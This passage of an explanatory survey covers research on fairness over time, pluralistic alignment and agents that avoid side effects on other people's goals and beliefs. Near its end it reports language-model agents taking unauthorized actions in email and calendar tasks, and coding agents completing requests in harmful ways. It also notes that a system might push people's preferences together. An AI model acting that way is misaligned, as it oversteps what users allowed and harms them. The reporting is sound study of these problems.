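- *Long-term fairness* considers only how people stand at the end. AABB and ABAB are equally fair.
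- *Periodic fairness* checks at regular intervals. With a check after every two steps, only ABAB is equal each time.
- *Anytime fairness* checks after every step. Neither order is always equal, and with items that can't be divided no order could be.
- *Bounded fairness* checks whenever some condition holds, for example each time another dozen items have gone out.

The checks can also give a score instead of a pass or fail. One common score is Nash welfare, the product of everyone's totals, which is higher when a given number of items is spread more evenly. In their experiments, Alamdari and colleagues add 1 to each total before multiplying, then take the logarithm of the product. Without the logarithm, AABB scores 2, 3, 6 and 9 after the four steps and ABAB scores 2, 4, 6 and 9, so ABAB scores higher overall.

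A single score for each moment doesn't record who was behind. The paper therefore also measures how far each person is above or below the average at each step and adds up the differences. A's differences sum to 2 under AABB, 1 under ABAB, and 0 under ABBA, where A is ahead after the first step and B after the third. By this measure, taking turns at going first (ABBA) is fairer than alternating (ABAB).

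To act fairly, an agent needs to remember what each person has received. This memory plays the same role as the state of a reward machine. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is enough only if a finite state machine could compute everyone's standing. Such a machine can't keep an unlimited running count, for the same reason that a reward machine can't retrace an arbitrarily long path. If the process has a fixed length, though, the agent can store the counts.

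Their algorithm, FairQCM, applies the idea behind CRM to this memory. After each real decision, it generates the experiences the agent would have had if people's earlier totals had been different. In the main test, a shop bakes one doughnut per step for 100 steps and has five customers, each at the counter 80% of the time. A doughnut for an absent customer goes to waste. For every real step, FairQCM adds up to 32 imagined ones in which each customer has already had one or two more doughnuts. It reached higher Nash welfare than the other learning methods, including one with the same memory but no imagined experiences. Its training batches were 32 times as large as that method's, so it needed fewer real decisions but more computation for each.

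The second test simulated a bank lending to two groups, whose members initially had a 50% and a 90% chance of repaying. The bank had to earn a profit margin of at least 10% while keeping the number of loans to each group as equal as possible. All the methods learned to make the required profit, and FairQCM had the best fairness score. With only four applicants in total, the simulation tests the algorithm but provides little evidence about real lending. The designer still has to decide before training whether equal numbers of loans are fair to groups with such different risks.

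Storing complete counts becomes impractical in a process that runs for years. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) addresses this by giving older events less weight, which keeps the memory bounded however long the process lasts. For example, if the weight of each doughnut falls by 10% per step, no customer's total can exceed 10. However, a person who was passed over long ago gradually loses any claim to compensation.

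### Different people's values at different times

In *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024), Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith extend this framework from sharing out goods to pluralistic alignment, the aim of making AI systems reflect the values of many different people. When people disagree, it may be impossible to satisfy everyone with a single decision, but a series of decisions can satisfy different people at different times. Klassen and his coauthors call this "temporal pluralism".

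Their example is an AI assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, it counts how often each friend has had their preferred kind of food. The score is the product of the counts from every check, so if one friend gets no preferred meal in the first ten dinners, the score is zero whatever happens later.

Klassen and colleagues consider a simpler rule, satisfying each person a fair fraction of the time, but point out that some periods may matter more than others. People may also care about the order of events, as when one person wants dessert after the main course and another wants it first. Preferences change too, and an AI system could itself change them. Since a group that agrees is easier to satisfy, the system might have an incentive to make people's preferences more alike.

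This position paper contains no experiments and leaves open which scoring rules would suit real groups. It suggests that designers could learn from turn-taking and queuing, which people already use to share things over time. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) cites the paper for its point that preferences change, so a set of answers that represents a population well today may not do so later.

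## Avoiding side effects on other people and agents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a robot whose objective is to cross a room. The robot breaks a vase in its path because the objective doesn't include keeping the vase intact. An *underspecified objective* is a goal or reward that leaves out things people care about. A *side effect* is any change an agent makes that its objective doesn't specify, and a *negative* side effect is an undesirable one. In a more extreme example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, a robot sent to buy coffee kills everyone ahead of it in the shop.

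Designers usually deal with such problems by correcting the reward function after each mistake. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that this is tedious and doesn't prevent unforeseen side effects. They looked for a general penalty instead.

### Protecting the agent's own abilities

In their method, the agent assumes that after its current task it will get another, unknown task in the same place. When it finishes, it receives an extra reward of

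β × (F(1)V₁(s) + F(2)V₂(s) + …),

where s is the state it leaves behind, F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, Vᵢ(s) is how well the agent could do that task from s, and β is a weight. An agent that breaks the vase can never put flowers in it, so it loses some of this reward. An older method rewarded the agent for being able to return to its starting state. That fails when a task requires something irreversible. Once a robot has broken eggs for an omelette, it loses nothing more by setting the kitchen on fire.

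The new reward can give the robot a reason to interfere with people. For example, if a person is about to eat some food, the robot has a reason to take it away, because a later task might involve that food. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the result with what would have happened under a default policy, such as doing nothing, so the agent gains nothing by saving options that would have disappeared anyway. They prove that this removes the incentive to interfere if chance plays no part in the environment.

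Turner and Saxena's *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) arrives at a similar trade-off between the reward an agent was given and its ability to achieve a range of future tasks.

Both methods protect what the agent itself can do later. A tall robot that puts the salt on a high shelf gets no penalty because it can still reach the salt, even if nobody else in the house can. Klassen and his co-authors instead consider what others can still do, an idea Turner had discussed informally in 2019. They turned it into algorithms for planning and for reinforcement learning.

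### Planning around other agents' goals

In 2022 Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues published the planning version, *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*. In their main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it touches, and animals can't enter oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares.

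A planner describes a state by its *fluents*, facts that can change, such as whether a given square is oily. The paper defines three kinds of side effect:

- A plan has a *fluent side effect* if it changes a fluent that the goal didn't mention.
- It has a *goal side effect* if another agent could have reached some goal before the plan but can't afterwards, whatever it does.
- It has a *policy side effect* if another agent could have reached its goal by following a particular policy before the plan, but that policy no longer works.

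The truck blocks all three of the animals' goals if it drives straight to the factory. If it cleans the right squares, the beaver can reach the tree but not the wood, and the raccoon can reach the fountain by a different route. This second plan has one goal side effect but two policy side effects, because the raccoon has to change its route.

To find the best plan, Klassen and colleagues rewrite the problem so that an ordinary cost-minimizing planner can solve it. In the version for fluents, the agent reaches its goal and then performs a special "end" action, after which it can no longer change anything. It must then check off every fluent, at a cost of 0 if the fluent is unchanged and 1 if it has changed. The lowest-cost plan is therefore the one that changes the fewest fluents.

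The version for policies uses regression to find which states each policy would still succeed from. In the version for goals, the planner saves a copy of the final state, looks for a plan for the beaver, restores the copy, looks for a plan for the raccoon, and incurs a penalty for each goal it gives up on. These penalties can differ. If each penalty equals the probability that its agent and goal will come next, the plan with the lowest total penalty is the one least likely to obstruct whoever acts next. The technical appendix contains proofs that all three versions are correct.

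The experiments used the truck example and nine problems adapted from standard planning tests, in which planes carry passengers, robots paint floor tiles and hoists move crates. Added up over the ten problems, the results were:

| What the planner minimizes | Fluents changed | Policies blocked (of 52) | Goals blocked (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Changed fluents | 50 | 33 | 4 |
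| Blocked policies | – | 11 | – |
| Blocked goals | – | – | 1 |

Changing as little as possible is a poor substitute for considering how a plan affects others. In one floor-painting problem, the plan that minimized changes altered 2 fluents instead of 6, but it blocked a goal that was still achievable after the ordinary plan.

Ordinary planning took at most half a second, while planning to protect goals took 14 to 97 seconds. The method also scales badly. When the researchers tripled the number of objects in one storage problem by adding only irrelevant ones, the time needed to protect policies rose from about 7 seconds to 210. The method considers only what others can do immediately after the plan and assumes that nobody else acts while the agent is working.

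### Rewarding an agent for being considerate

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to reinforcement learning in *Be Considerate*. During its task, the agent receives its usual reward r₁, multiplied by a weight α₁. On the last step it receives

α₁r₁ + γα₂F(s′),

where s′ is the final state, γ is the discount factor and F(s′) measures how well others can expect to do from there. The authors call α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". An agent with α₂ = 0 is indifferent to everyone else. If there is no discounting and F covers only the agent's own future tasks, the formula reduces to the simple version of Krakovna and colleagues' method.

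The agent doesn't know exactly what others want, so it has a set of possible value functions V, each with a probability. The paper combines them in three ways. The first takes the average of V(s′), weighted by probability. The second takes the lowest V(s′), to protect whoever would do worst. The third averages the lower of V(s′) and V(s₀), the value of the initial state, so the agent loses reward for making things worse but gains none for making them better.

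Suppose a robot has finished playing with a doll, and Ann, Ben or Cal is equally likely to want it next. Each of them loses 1 point per step needed to reach it. Ignoring the robot's own effort, the three rules choose three different places:

| Where the robot leaves the doll | Ann | Ben | Cal | Average | Lowest | No credit for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it was | −6 | −6 | −3 | −5 | −6 | **−5** |
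| Near Ann and Ben | −1 | −1 | −9 | **−3.7** | −9 | −7 |
| In the middle | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | **−5** | −5.7 |

Alamdari and colleagues ran a similar test with six agents, and the rules led to the same differences in behavior. An agent that protected only its own abilities left the doll by its own door, and one with no extra reward carried it away. In a 2021 preprint of *Be Considerate*, Alamdari and colleagues note that an agent following the third rule could still cause a negative side effect and then do just enough good to make up for it.

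They also tested the averaging rule in a simulated kitchen. After making a salad, the considerate agent took one extra step to close the fridge so the food inside didn't spoil. An agent that protected its own abilities did the same. After cooking with peanuts, this second agent, which had no allergies, cleaned the kitchen in one step, but the next cook was allergic and still couldn't use it. The considerate agent took two steps to disinfect the kitchen. When the next cook wanted to bake cookies, the considerate agent turned on the oven before leaving, which saved the cook two steps.

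The final reward can also give an agent a reason never to finish. If the others' expected returns are negative, the agent can put off the penalty by continuing to act. The paper proves that this can't happen with the averaging rule if every step gives the agent a negative reward, there is no discounting and the task can be finished.

### Whose interests count

The agent can also have a separate caring coefficient for each person. In one of the paper's examples, a robot walks to an exit and then Bob does, each losing 1 point per step. Alice has a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 points each time someone walks through it. The robot can build a fence by giving up 50 points, which also forces Bob to go around the garden.

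The paper doesn't give the lengths of the paths, so suppose that the short one takes 6 steps and the detour 10. The robot gives itself and Bob a weight of 1. Leaving out Alice's own walk to the exit, the totals for different weights on Alice are:

| Robot's choice | Robot | Bob | Alice | Weight 0 | Weight 1 | Weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the garden | −6 | −6 | −40 | **−12** | −52 | −412 |
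| Around it | −10 | −6 | −20 | −16 | **−36** | −216 |
| Fence, then around it | −60 | −10 | 0 | −70 | −70 | **−70** |

With a weight of 10 on Alice, the robot builds the fence, although the three of them would do better overall if it walked around. A similar result appeared in a Minecraft-like world where two agents needed the same key. With a low caring coefficient, the first agent returned the key and lost little by doing so. With a high coefficient, it also carried materials for the second agent and did so much extra work that their average reward fell.

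The example also assumes that 20 points of Alice's annoyance equal 20 of Bob's steps. If she lost 60 points per intrusion, she would get her fence even with a weight of 1. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different people's rewards may be on very different scales and that the right coefficients are hard to find. This matters most if people report their own values, since anyone could gain by exaggerating. The researchers also warn that someone could set a coefficient to make an agent harm a person on purpose.

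In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) present the same method as a way to respect people with different values. They propose that an agent should pursue its goals while helping to maximize the welfare of the whole group. It should also protect other people's ability to act when their welfare depends on that ability. To decide how to distribute welfare, they suggest considering the person who would be worst off, giving more weight to people with lower expected returns, or having the group vote. These rules can conflict, and they don't choose among them. The paper has no new experiments, and they write that it "does not resolve" the challenge of defining pluralistic alignment for agents.

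### Where knowledge of others' values comes from

In most of these experiments, the researchers told the agent exactly what the others valued. They suggest that a real system might learn this with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour. If the estimates are wrong, the agent may fail to accommodate people or even harm them.

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) object in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* that other people's rewards are difficult to obtain in practice, so their agent relies on its own experience. It generates random reward functions, learns how much each situation is worth under them, and estimates how another person is doing by evaluating that person's situation as if it were its own.

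They tested this in a small grid based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent rescued the trapped person in at least 99.5% of episodes. In the basic version, it left over 99% of the vats intact when nobody was trapped. An agent with only a penalty for side effects almost never rescued anyone, because doing so meant breaking a vat.

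But Tong and colleagues designed the grid so that the agent could get trapped in a vat too, and so could learn that this is bad. A robot without allergies can't learn from its own experience why the peanut kitchen is dangerous. Their method needs less information about other people, but it assumes that the world affects them in much the same way as it affects the agent. They compared it with a standard learning method and an earlier empathy method, but not with the considerate agent.

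### Side effects on beliefs

A robot can also cause problems by changing what people know. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines an epistemic side effect as a change to someone's knowledge or beliefs that the agent's objective didn't specify. For example, if a robot moves a person's dishes while she is out, she will wrongly believe that they are still in the old cupboard. McIlraith (2023) argued in a talk on this work that such effects may be more dangerous than physical ones, because people can't see a false belief the way they can see a broken vase.

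The considerate reward needs one change to cover these cases, a new value function V(h, s). A person who can't see everything acts on what she has observed, so her prospects depend on both her observations h and the actual state s. For example, h determines where she looks for the dishes, and s determines whether she finds them.

A poster by Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, describes five kitchen scenarios. The robot cooks first, and the person then comes in without having seen what it did. The table gives the reward she loses because of the robot:

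| Scenario | Robot ignores her | Robot assumes she sees everything | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: she needs the dishes | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| B: she needs the utensils | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| C: she needs the dishes but checks only one cupboard | can't finish | 0 | 0 |
| D: the floor is wet and the robot may knock over the warning sign | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| E: the robot may leave a cupboard of expired food open | −8 | −8 | 0 |

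In A, B and C, the robot doesn't know whether she will want the dishes or the utensils. With the new method, it gives up 4 extra points of its own reward to put both back where she expects them. In D, it walks around the sign, since she would otherwise think the floor was dry and slip. In E, a true belief would harm her, because she would see that there was food in the cupboard but not that it had expired, and would get sick from eating it.

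The method misses other cases because it never represents her beliefs directly and accounts for them only through what she would do and how much reward she would lose. If the robot moves a plate that she never uses, she has a false belief, but the robot is not penalized. The method also makes it hard to represent a task whose aim is to find something out, such as checking whether there is any milk. Klassen's work on planning with epistemic preferences does represent beliefs explicitly.

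The researchers also wrote the person's possible policies by hand. In C, the robot was wrong about how she would search but still succeeded, because putting everything back works however she searches. The same kind of error could make it fail in other cases. Klassen and colleagues suggest using more realistic models of human belief, possibly by asking a language model what people would believe in a given situation. It would still be unclear which beliefs to protect, since people sometimes approve of false ones, such as a child's belief in the tooth fairy.

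### Incomplete goals and learned models

Klassen's most explicit published statement on AI risk is a 2022 paper with McIlraith and Muise, *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*. They argue that planning has so far avoided much of the side effects problem because the same people usually wrote both the model and the goal. Those people described only what mattered for the task and knew what every term meant. If a program learns the model from data instead, the person setting the goal may know much less about it.

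The paper lists six ways in which a goal can end up incomplete:

1. The person doesn't realize that a side effect is possible, and never had to think it through while building a model.
2. They misunderstand a term in the model, such as how little an object must be to count as "small".
3. They don't know that the model has a term for what they want to protect.
4. The model has no such term.
5. The model wrongly implies that the side effect can't happen, and the person relies on it.
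6. They expect the system to use common sense, as another person would. The authors suggest that this will happen more often as untrained people start using planners, especially if they can give instructions in ordinary language.

Learned models could also help planners avoid side effects. A hand-written model for moving a robot may not include vases. A large, general-purpose learned model might represent whether a vase is broken, so a planner could detect the damage even if the user never thought of it. But this works only if the learning program records more effects than its immediate task requires. Klassen and colleagues call for research on this, and for safety benchmarks for planners, databases of common human preferences, and systems that monitor for side effects while carrying out a plan.

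*Expectation Alignment* by Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) also starts from what the user believes, but it casts doubt on an assumption in Klassen's work. A considerate agent adds to the reward it was given, which it treats as incomplete but basically right. Mechergui and Sreedharan describe a user who has mixed up two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. Any reward that seems right to this user sends the agent to the wrong state, so there is no "true" reward for the agent to complete.

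Their solution is to work out what the user expected to happen and ask about doubtful cases. In grids of up to 12 by 12 squares, their program asked between 1 and 14 questions on average. However, a computer answered the questions, always correctly. The program also needed to know in advance how the user thought the world worked, which may be as hard to learn as other people's values.

### Language-model agents

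Klassen's experiments used small grids and planning problems, but the problem they address also occurs in current language-model agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent took an action the user hadn't authorized, such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person. The rate was 38.8% for ambiguous requests and averaged 8.4% for the others. This fits the last item on the 2022 list, since users who leave something unsaid rely on the agent to fill it in sensibly.

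*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests coding agents on harmless requests that they can complete in harmful ways. The agents completed over 95.1% of the tasks on average but did so safely only 37.0% of the time. Because the benchmark targets such failures, that figure doesn't measure how often they happen in ordinary use.

Neither benchmark tests whether a considerate reward would help. Klassen's methods need a description of the possible states and an estimate of what each is worth to other people. The grid experiments supply both, but an agent sorting someone's email has no list of states and their values. A language model might provide rough estimates, though it could introduce its own biases.

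*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied how Anthropic's model Claude treats others when nobody has explicitly told it how much weight to give them. Claude monitored conversations between AI agents and could step in when one turned hostile, but this would leave other conversations unreviewed. In three of the six conversations, the number left unreviewed affected whether Claude intervened. It always intervened when that number was below three, and did so less often as the number rose. The paper also warns about agents that treat others differently depending on which model they run on. For example, if a lender's agent gave less credit to GPT agents than to Claude agents, it would be unfair to the customers who had sent the GPT agents.
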